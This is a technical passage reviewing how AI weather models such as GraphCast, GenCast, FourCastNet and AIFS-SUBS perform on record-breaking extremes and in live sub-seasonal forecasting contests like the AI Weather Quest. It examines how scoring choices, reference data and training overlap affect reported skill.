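Part of this pattern would appear even without a cap. Suppose the possible temperatures for one day follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the existing record is 40 °C. A perfect forecast of the mean is 38 °C. Over many such days, those that break the record average 41.05 °C, so the forecast looks 3.05 °C too low on them. Days above 42 °C average 42.75 °C, and the apparent error grows to 4.75 °C.

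GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi produce forecasts close to this mean. HRES is a single physical run, which can land above or below the mean, so selecting the hottest outcomes favours it. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by selecting cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still had smaller errors in those cases.

The choice of reference data also complicates that result. In the main comparison, the researchers scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own analysis. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid, with a common reference for all models. In two-day forecasts of ERA5's heat and cold records, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when all were scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all were scored against its analysis. On observed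 wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence of a weakness in the early AI models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

A forecast that is too mild can still be useful if it rises whenever a record is likely. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated all forecasts in the same way before scoring them. In most cases, the AI models then had more potential to predict records than the physics-based models. But the recalibration used the test data, as an oracle bias correction does.

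#### Ensembles tested on the records of 2022

An ensemble can assign some probability to a record even when its mean stays below the record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles from Google, an operational version of GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The comparison uses heat records over land in 2022, again relative to 1979–2017. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

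| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score, 3 days ahead | Records above every member, all lead times |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected with EMOS | 14% | 9–16% |
| Operational GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The EMOS correction, trained on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, removed most of the physics-based ensemble's complete misses. It did so partly by predicting records too often, and its Brier score was still worse than the AI models' scores.

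These scores used ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference. The AI ensembles' advantage was smaller when measured against weather stations, where 50–52% of records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Results against ERA5 were mixed. ERA5 and the operational analysis often differed on whether a record had occurred, and Wessel and colleagues found that AI models reproduce the biases of their training data.

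WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so some of its test cases may not have exceeded its training range. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead used records from 1979–2021 and tested four AI ensembles on 2022. Their main score was the part of the CRPS beyond the record. The table gives the range of improvements over ECMWF's ensemble, with ERA5 as the reference.

| Record | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
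|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |

For wind, three of the ensembles improved the two-day score by 16% to 19%, but a small version of GenCast made it 29% worse.

A model can score better on heat without better forecasting the records that occurred. At a lead time of two days, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases without a record, where it assigned a lower probability to one occurring. The physics-based ensemble may also have been at a disadvantage because the records came from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from the ensemble's. With the operational analysis as the reference, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based one at the heat-record threshold.

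These results weaken the claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond past records. They do not test the models in a climate as warm as the simulated 2049, because the 2022 records occurred only a few years after most of the models' training data ended.

### Storms stronger than any in training

A local record may still resemble weather that the model has learned from elsewhere. To test this, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong storms from FourCastNet's training data and retrained it from the beginning. They made five sets of training data:

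- The full ERA5 record for 1979–2015.
- The same record without times when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5.
- A record of the same reduced length that kept those storms, to control for the loss of data.
- Two records without strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They trained five models on each training set and tested them on 20 storms from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5 strength in ERA5, defined as a pressure below 970 hPa. Running the models from slightly different starting conditions produced 5,100 forecasts for each training set.

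The models trained on the full record forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, but made the storms somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the models trained without strong storms, pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When these models started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they weakened it. Models trained on a shorter record that kept strong storms gave results similar to those trained on the full record, so the amount of data was not the cause. All these models were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so a standard score would not have revealed the failure.

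Removing strong storms from one basin harmed the forecasts much less. The models still forecast strengthening in that basin, with many storms reaching central pressures well below 970 hPa, apparently because they had learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. Deep storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, probably because different processes drive them.

ERA5 shows 60 mm of rain falling around Dubai in 12 hours in April 2024, compared with a maximum of 33 mm there in the training years. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, while FuXi stayed below 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well. The training data contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain, and the paper found no evidence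 that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

As the climate warms, a heatwave that is new to one region may resemble past heatwaves in a hotter region, which a model can learn from. The model has no such examples for weather more extreme than any similar event in the global record.

#### Comparisons with physics-based cyclone forecasts

The retraining experiment used ERA5 as its reference and did not include a physics-based forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on cyclones in 2025, but did not restrict the comparison to storms stronger than those in training. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, and operational GenCast did so for 78%. Both AI models underestimated peak winds relative to ECMWF's analysis in the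 first part of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble's average wind error stayed below 10%.

Training data designed for cyclones may reduce this weakness. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global analyses. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made, on average, at least a day later. These results show that an AI model can forecast intensity well, but they do not show that it can forecast storms outside the range of its training data.

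### Remedies

#### Inputs that change less with warming

One proposal, which Landsberg and Barnes attribute to Beucler and colleagues (2024), is to transform a model's inputs so that they vary less with the climate. For example, warming of 2 K lets air hold about 14% more water vapour, so air with 10 grams of vapour per kilogram would contain 11.4 grams at the same relative humidity. The higher vapour content may fall outside the model's training range, but using relative humidity as the input instead would keep the value unchanged.

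This method addresses a change in the inputs but cannot supply missing information such as sea-ice cover. Rackow and colleagues tested the weather models as released, without transformed inputs, so their results do not show how much of the drift the method would remove. They suggest adding sea ice, other ocean variables and soil moisture as inputs, but had not yet tested that either. ACE2's bias shows that adding carbon dioxide alone is not enough.

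#### Training on simulated warmer climates

Physics-based climate models can provide training examples of weather that has not yet happened. Landsberg and Barnes cite Clark and colleagues (2022) for this approach, and Zhang and colleagues recommend adding simulated record-breaking events. Neither Landsberg and Barnes nor Zhang's team tested the approach on the models they examined.

The closest evidence comes from the cyclone experiment of Sun and colleagues, in which FourCastNet forecast strong storms in one ocean better when its training data included strong storms from another. This suggests that added examples can help if their physics matches that of the events to be forecast. The experiment used real storms, as represented in ERA5. Simulated storms would also introduce the climate model's errors. For example, a weather model trained on a simulation with an overly warm ocean might drift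 towards that ocean's temperatures instead of the real ones.

#### Holding the global average in place

*WIND* (Aich, Fürst and colleagues, 2026) corrected the drift while the forecast was running. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a weather map remains. At each stage, the method compares the map's global average temperature and humidity with chosen targets and adjusts the map to bring them closer. Local weather can still develop freely, and the model needs no retraining.

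The researchers applied this to Storm Bernd, which brought extreme rain to Germany in July 2021. They made the starting state 2 K warmer, raised its humidity by 14%, and ran 50 forecasts of 24 hours each, with and without the adjustment.

| Forecast | Change in peak rainfall |
|---|---|
| Warmer start, no adjustment | +7.0% |
| Warmer start, global averages held in place | +13.9% |

Without the adjustment, the forecast kept only half of the increase in rain, which shows how quickly a forecast can be pulled towards the training climate. With it, the increase was close to the 14% that simple theory predicts for 2 K of warming. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had added 14% more moisture to the forecast and held the global average at that level. The warmer storm's rainfall can't be checked against observations, and WIND also underestimated the real storm's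 rainfall, partly because of its coarse grid.

The experiment shows that the method can preserve a chosen amount of warming for a day in one storm, but not that it makes forecasts of real weather more accurate. Forecasts can also have the correct global average and still contain regional errors, as GraphCast's 2049 forecasts did.

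## AI sub-seasonal forecasts tested in real time

Researchers tested most of the models and corrections described so far on past dates, whose weather was already known. In the AI Weather Quest, a competition ECMWF has run since August 2025, teams submit forecasts in real time for three and four weeks ahead. The leading entry in the first six months was a learned correction of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It forecast rainfall about as well in its first live season as in tests on earlier years. Few other entries beat climatology, and the live record is still too short to settle most comparisons.

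### What live testing changes

Live forecasting prevents the unfair corrections that raised the scores of some El Niño models, because those corrections depend on later observations that do not exist yet. Developers also cannot tune a model on the test period or choose a period that suits it.

Real-time forecasters also need their inputs to arrive on time, and a test on archived data would not reveal delays. According to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026), the leading team had to produce its forecasts at weekends because it received ECMWF's forecasts late.

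Teams in the Quest still have some advantages. Each team can enter up to three models, and only one has to do well. Teams can also retrain or change their models between forecasts, whereas the US temperature models stayed the same throughout their ten-year test. The Quest therefore measures the skill of systems that developers maintain, not how much skill a model would lose if left unchanged.

### The Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo

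The US Bureau of Reclamation and NOAA ran an earlier live contest, the Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo, from April 2017 to April 2018. Every two weeks, contestants forecast average temperature and total rainfall at 514 grid points in the western United States, for 15–28 and 29–42 days ahead (Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues, 2018, *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting in the Western U.S. with Machine Learning*).

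The score was the cosine similarity between the forecast and observed departures from the 1981–2010 average:

skill = Σ(f × o) / √(Σf² × Σo²)

Here f and o are the forecast and observed departures at each grid point. Doubling every f leaves the score unchanged, but adding the same offset to every f changes it. If the observed departures at four points are 1, −1, 2 and −2 °C, a perfect forecast scores 1, and the same forecast with a warm bias of 2 °C scores 0.62.

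To qualify for a prize, contestants had to beat a bias-corrected CFSv2 forecast and a simple forecast from recent weather. The organisers estimated the CFSv2 correction from 1999–2010, so it used no later data and avoided the years before CFSv2's 1999 break.

Hwang and colleagues built a system that combines two regressions. One input was an average of forecasts from physics-based models, but they had to leave out two of the ten available models because these did not update reliably during the contest. The system had higher skill than the top competitor for both temperature and rainfall at both lead times, although this comparison was possible only after the contest. In a longer test on 2011–2018, combining the system with bias-corrected CFSv2 forecasts raised CFSv2's skill by 40–50% for temperature and by 129–169% for rainfall.

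### How the AI Weather Quest scores forecasts

Each week, teams in the Quest submit global forecasts for days 19–25 (week 3) and days 26–32 (week 4). They forecast temperature and rainfall over land, and sea-level pressure everywhere. For each grid cell, the past 20 years of observations define five equally likely categories, which for temperature range from the coldest fifth of weeks to the hottest fifth. A forecast assigns a probability to each category.

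The ranked probability score (RPS) compares cumulative probabilities. Let F(k) be the forecast probability that the outcome falls in category k or lower, and let O(k) be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Then

RPS = [F(1) − O(1)]² + … + [F(5) − O(5)]²

Lower is better, and a forecast loses more for missing by several categories than by one. The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) compares the total with that of climatology, which gives every category a probability of 20%:

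RPSS = 1 − (total RPS of the forecast) / (total RPS of climatology)

The totals cover all weeks and grid cells, weighted by area. A perfect forecast scores 1, climatology scores 0, and a forecast worse than climatology scores below 0.

Suppose a forecast gives probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, from coldest to hottest. Its score for a single week depends heavily on the outcome:

| Category that occurs | RPS of climatology | RPS of the forecast | RPSS |
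|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest fifth | 1.200 | 0.765 | 0.36 |
| Middle fifth | 0.400 | 0.465 | −0.16 |
| Coldest fifth | 1.200 | 1.765 | −0.47 |

If the forecaster issues these probabilities many times and they are exactly right, the long-run RPSS is only 0.08. The forecast gives the hottest category three times the probability of the coldest, so a forecast that scores 0.08 can still be useful.

Warming makes climatology easier to beat in temperature forecasts. Suppose the climate somewhere has warmed by 0.3 °C since the middle of the 20-year reference period, and weekly temperatures there have a standard deviation of 1 °C. A forecast that only adds 0.3 °C to climatology would score about 0.05 without predicting any weather. Where the standard deviation is 3 °C, the same forecast would score less than 0.01.

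### Results from the first year

The Quest ranks teams over 13-week periods. Missing one week excludes a model from the full-period ranking, and the organisers could not relax this rule in the first year, according to ECMWF's *AI WQ Advisory Board mtg 6 Summary of results* (2026). The table combines participation figures from *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) with results from *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026). The last column counts models whose average score over the three variables was positive at both lead times.

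| Period | Teams | Models | Eligible for a full-period score | Better than climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | 35 | 60 | 13 | 5 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 37 | 66 | 18 | 7 |

Talib and colleagues report 39 eligible models over the two periods, but the counts for the separate periods, 13 and 18, add up to only 31. The smaller figures may count teams instead of models. If so, the share of eligible teams that beat climatology was almost the same in both periods, at 38% and 39%.

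The model MicroDuet ranked first at both lead times in both periods. Its team, MicroEnsemble, includes researchers from Microsoft and several universities. Over the 26 weeks, MicroDuet was significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for all three variables at both lead times. The best model that used no physics-based forecasts and the best hybrid of the two approaches each had a clear advantage over the ensemble only for rainfall.

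ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU (a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 among the top scorers for March to May 2026. ECMWF planned to present the next rankings at its annual awards webinar in September 2026.

ECMWF reports that more teams and models beat climatology as the year went on. In March, Talib and colleagues suggested that teams were improving their systems. ECMWF later checked this by counting the models with a positive average score each week, and counting separately those that had taken part in at least 80% of weeks. The number of skilful models in this second group stayed fairly stable, so ECMWF attributes much of the increase to new entrants.

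The weather also affected the counts. Skill was particularly high during the El Niño–La Niña event under way at the time and during heatwaves outside the tropics. A rise in scores over a few months may therefore mean that the weather became easier to predict.

### Adaptive bias correction

MicroDuet's main component grew out of an earlier method for forecasting single values. Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, average the output of three simple models:

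- **Dynamical++** starts from a physics-based forecast. It subtracts the average past forecast for that place and time of year, and adds the average observation. It can also average forecasts issued on several recent dates.
- **Climatology++** ignores the physics-based forecast and predicts the average or median of past observations around the same calendar date.
- **Persistence++** fits a linear regression at each grid point, which combines the physics-based forecast, climatology and recent observations.

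The first two models have settings, such as how many days around the calendar date to include. For each new forecast, the method tries each setting on the preceding three years and uses the one with the smallest error. It trains only on two-week periods that ended before the forecast's issue date, so tests on past years have the same data cutoff as real-time forecasts.

Mouatadid and colleagues tested the method on forecasts for the contiguous United States from 2018 to 2021, measuring skill with the Rodeo's cosine score. The method raised the skill of ECMWF's temperature forecasts by 60–90%, from a baseline of 0.18–0.25, and the skill of its rainfall forecasts by 40–69%, from a baseline of 0.11–0.15.

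Adaptive bias correction also did better than three other corrections, including a neural network. Those three trained only on data from before 2018, while adaptive bias correction kept adding new data until 2021. Some of its lead may therefore come from newer training data. Refitting the other corrections on the same schedule would show how much.

The updates reduced the average cold bias of CFSv2 from 1.2 to 0.18 °C, but reduced ECMWF's dry bias only from 8.1 to 6.2 mm. Mouatadid and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors may reflect recent regional changes in the weather.

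### Probabilistic bias correction

Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, adapted the method to correct probabilities directly. Their version, probabilistic bias correction, learns from ECMWF's hindcasts and past real-time forecasts, paired with ERA5. It works separately for each grid cell and for each boundary between categories:

1. It calculates the share of ensemble members below the boundary. If 35 of 100 members fall in the coldest fifth, the starting probability is 35%.
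2. Debias++ compares past probabilities with what happened at the same time of year over the past 20 years. If the forecasts gave the coldest fifth an average probability of 28% but it occurred 20% of the time, Debias++ subtracts 8 points, which leaves 27%. It uses 14, 28 or 35 days on either side of the calendar date, whichever gave the best score over the latest three years.
3. Persistence++ fits a regression to past outcomes, coded as 1 if the weather fell below the boundary and 0 if it did not. The inputs are the forecast probability, the frequency of that outcome in the preceding 20 years, and whether it occurred in two recent weeks.
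4. The method adjusts both sets of probabilities where necessary, so that they stay between 0 and 1 and never decrease from one boundary to the next.
5. It averages the two results.

Guan and colleagues retrain the correction every day with whatever data are available, but it still adapts slowly because Debias++ averages over 20 years. It would remove only about 5% of a bias that had appeared in the real-time forecasts a year earlier. The three-year tuning period affects how many days around the calendar date Debias++ uses, but not how many years. New hindcasts from an upgraded model could make the correction adapt considerably faster.

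MicroDuet applies probabilistic bias correction to ECMWF's ensemble and to the output of PoET, the transformer that kept most of its skill through ECMWF's 2021 upgrades. Guan and colleagues trained a larger, sub-seasonal version of PoET on hindcasts for 2004–2022. Based on scores from 2024, they chose to average the two corrected forecasts for temperature, use only the corrected ECMWF ensemble for rainfall, and use only the corrected PoET output for pressure.

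#### Scores from past years and from live forecasts

Past and live scores are most comparable for rainfall, because MicroDuet applies the same rainfall correction to the same ensemble that Guan and colleagues tested on 2016–2024.

| Rainfall forecast | RPSS, 2016–2024 | RPSS, live, September–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF with its usual bias correction | Near 0 | Negative |
| ECMWF with probabilistic bias correction | About 0.07 | 0.06–0.07 |

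The correction reportedly tripled the raw ensemble's score of 0.023, which gives the figure of about 0.07. In the live season, all six physics-based systems in the comparison, including ECMWF's, did worse than climatology with the usual bias correction. An average of the six did better, but MicroDuet scored twice as high as the average in week 3 and three times as high in week 4.

The similar scores suggest that the correction lost little or no skill in live use. The test on past years already lacked much of the usual advantage of hindcast scoring, because it used archived real-time forecasts and only the observations available when ECMWF issued them. Those years could still have influenced how the researchers designed the method, and one autumn is too short to rule out a modest loss.

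Past scores for temperature and pressure depend on the years and models chosen. ECMWF's bias-corrected temperature forecasts scored 0.07–0.10 in 2016–2024, and the new correction raised this by 26–37%. PoET alone scored 0.16–0.19 in 2024, and the same correction raised this by only 5–7%. The correction raised pressure skill by 16–32% in the first test and by 15–23% in the second. A live score for one season would be meaningful only if compared with other scores from the same weeks.

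### AIFS-SUBS and the shift from reanalysis to operational analysis

MicroDuet still depends on a physics-based ensemble, but ECMWF also developed a sub-seasonal version of its AI weather model, AIFS, that produces the whole forecast itself. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, which moves forward one day at a time, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps. The model creates an ensemble by adding different random noise to each member.

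ECMWF trained the model on ERA5 for 1979–2006 and 2012–2024, and withheld 2007–2011 for testing. It then fine-tuned two versions on three-day forecasts:

- **AIFS-SUBS**, for real-time use, learned from ERA5 for 2015–2019 and from ECMWF's operational analyses for 2020–2024, in random order.
- **AIFS-SUBS-ERA5** learned only from ERA5 for 2015–2024. ECMWF entered it in the Quest as AIFSgaia.

#### Why the starting data matter

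ERA5 and the operational analysis can give different values for the same day. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's physics-based model, with a grid spacing of about 31 km and prescribed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The analysis in use since May 2026 has a spacing of about 9 km and updates the ocean and sea ice together with the atmosphere. A model trained on one may treat these differences as weather when it starts from the other.

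Schloer and colleagues observed the effect in the opposite direction when they started both versions from ERA5. AIFS-SUBS scored slightly lower than AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 over the Quest's first six months, which they attribute to its fine-tuning on operational analyses. The test does not show how AIFS-SUBS would perform from the analyses it was designed for.

The operational analyses in the model's training data came from several versions of ECMWF's system. Schloer and colleagues expect this variety to help the model cope with real-time conditions. A direct test would start the same model from ERA5 and from operational analyses on the same dates, before and after an upgrade.

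#### Why future years are a harder test than withheld years

For 2007–2011, AIFS-SUBS was about as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables beyond the second week. Some tropical forecasts, including those of near-surface temperature, were worse in weeks 5 and 6.

The withheld years are an easier test than future years would be, because the model trained on the climate both before and after them. If the climate warms steadily by 0.2 °C per decade, the withheld years are about 0.17 °C warmer than the average training year, but almost a third of the training years are later and warmer still. At that rate, the period of the live forecasts, August 2025 to February 2026, is about 0.5 °C warmer than the training average, and no training years come after it. If the model pulled its forecasts towards the training average, as some AI weather models do in warm climates, the resulting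 error would be about three times as large in the live forecasts as in the withheld years.

Training a model on years before and after the test period does not guarantee good results, as ACE2's cold bias showed. A model that passes such a test may still fail when the climate moves beyond its training data.

The scoring also used information that would not have been available in real time. Schloer and colleagues measured each year's forecasts relative to the model's average over the other four withheld years, including later ones. In the Quest, they had to use hindcasts for the preceding 20 years instead. The effect is probably small over five years, and the physics-based forecasts were treated the same way, but it makes the absolute scores less comparable with live ones.

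#### Six months of live forecasts

Over 29 weeks of live forecasts, AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 had a slightly higher average RPSS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but the difference was too small to show that either was better. The physics-based ensemble was better for temperature, the two were about equal for pressure, and AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 was significantly better for rainfall in week 3. It also scored significantly higher on average than FuXi-S2S, a Chinese AI model for sub-seasonal forecasts, although FuXi-S2S had the highest rainfall scores.

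The tests on withheld years and in real time both suggest that AIFS-SUBS is about as skilful as the physics-based ensemble. Their results can't show how much skill the model lost between the two periods, because the tests used different versions of it and different scores. ECMWF announced in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) that it now runs the model to produce experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

### GraphCast and FourCastNetV2 on overlapping and independent years

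Developers of most AI weather models kept only a few recent years for testing. To work around this, De Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*, tested GraphCast and FourCastNetV2 on two periods. They used a longer period that has many more forecasts but overlaps with the training data, and a shorter one that is independent of that data.

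| | Overlapping period | Independent period |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1981–2018 | January 2022–June 2024 |
| Forecasts from each AI model | 456 | 60 |
| Average subtracted from the AI forecasts | Each model's own, 1981–2018 | ERA5, 1981–2018 |
| Physics-based model for comparison | ACCESS-S2 | GC5, which is newer |

In both periods, the AI models were about as accurate overall as a single run of the physics-based model in weeks 3 and 4, and less accurate than its ensemble mean. The researchers ran each AI model only once per date, so neither could gain from averaging an ensemble. The skill maps for the two periods also looked similar, though those for the shorter period were noisier.

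GraphCast's forecasts of the Madden–Julian oscillation were the main exception. They were competitive with those of the other models in 1981–2018 but much poorer in 2022–2024. A change in the bias correction is a more likely explanation than memorisation of the training years. In the 1981–2018 test, subtracting GraphCast's own average removed its large wind errors around Indonesia. The 2022–2024 test subtracted the ERA5 average instead, which left those errors in. FourCastNetV2 had smaller wind errors there and lost much less skill.

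Rescoring the 1981–2018 forecasts with the ERA5 average would separate these explanations. If GraphCast's skill fell to the level of the later period, the bias would account for the loss. FourCastNetV2's training data ended in 2015, so another check would be to compare its 2016–2018 forecasts with those for earlier years, using the same correction throughout.

The GraphCast test also had a mismatch like the one in the AIFS-SUBS experiment. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned this version on ECMWF's operational data, but de Burgh-Day and colleagues initialized it from ERA5. Because they did this in both periods, the mismatch cannot easily explain the difference between the two periods, though it may have lowered the scores in both.

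### How much a short live record can prove

Each Quest period contains only 13 weekly forecasts for each variable and lead time. A simple sign test, which assumes the weeks are independent, finds a significant difference between two models at the 5% level only if one wins at least 11 of 13 weeks, or at least 19 of 26. Tests that also use the size of each win can detect smaller differences, but slow changes in the ocean make neighbouring weeks less independent, which weakens the evidence.

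If none of the 39 models had a real advantage over ECMWF's ensemble, about one would still appear significantly better by chance for a given variable and lead time. MicroDuet's lead is harder to attribute to chance because it was significant for all six combinations of variable and lead time, although the six tests are not independent.

Some events that give sub-seasonal forecasts skill are also rare, so one winter of live forecasts provides little evidence of how a model handles them. Even the five withheld years for AIFS-SUBS contained only four sudden stratospheric warmings, in which the strong winds high above the Arctic weaken and reverse, often bringing cold weather to northern Europe weeks later. De Burgh-Day and colleagues had too few cases of the Madden–Julian oscillation in their independent period to repeat their analysis of its effects on rainfall.

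ECMWF did not make a major upgrade to its physics-based ensemble during the first six months of the Quest either. MicroDuet's results for those months show that its correction worked on new weather with an unchanged forecast model. ECMWF introduced a new version in May 2026, close to the start of the Quest's fourth period. Comparing MicroDuet's lead over ECMWF's own bias-corrected forecasts before and after that date would give a first indication of how well MicroDuet's daily updates work after such a change.
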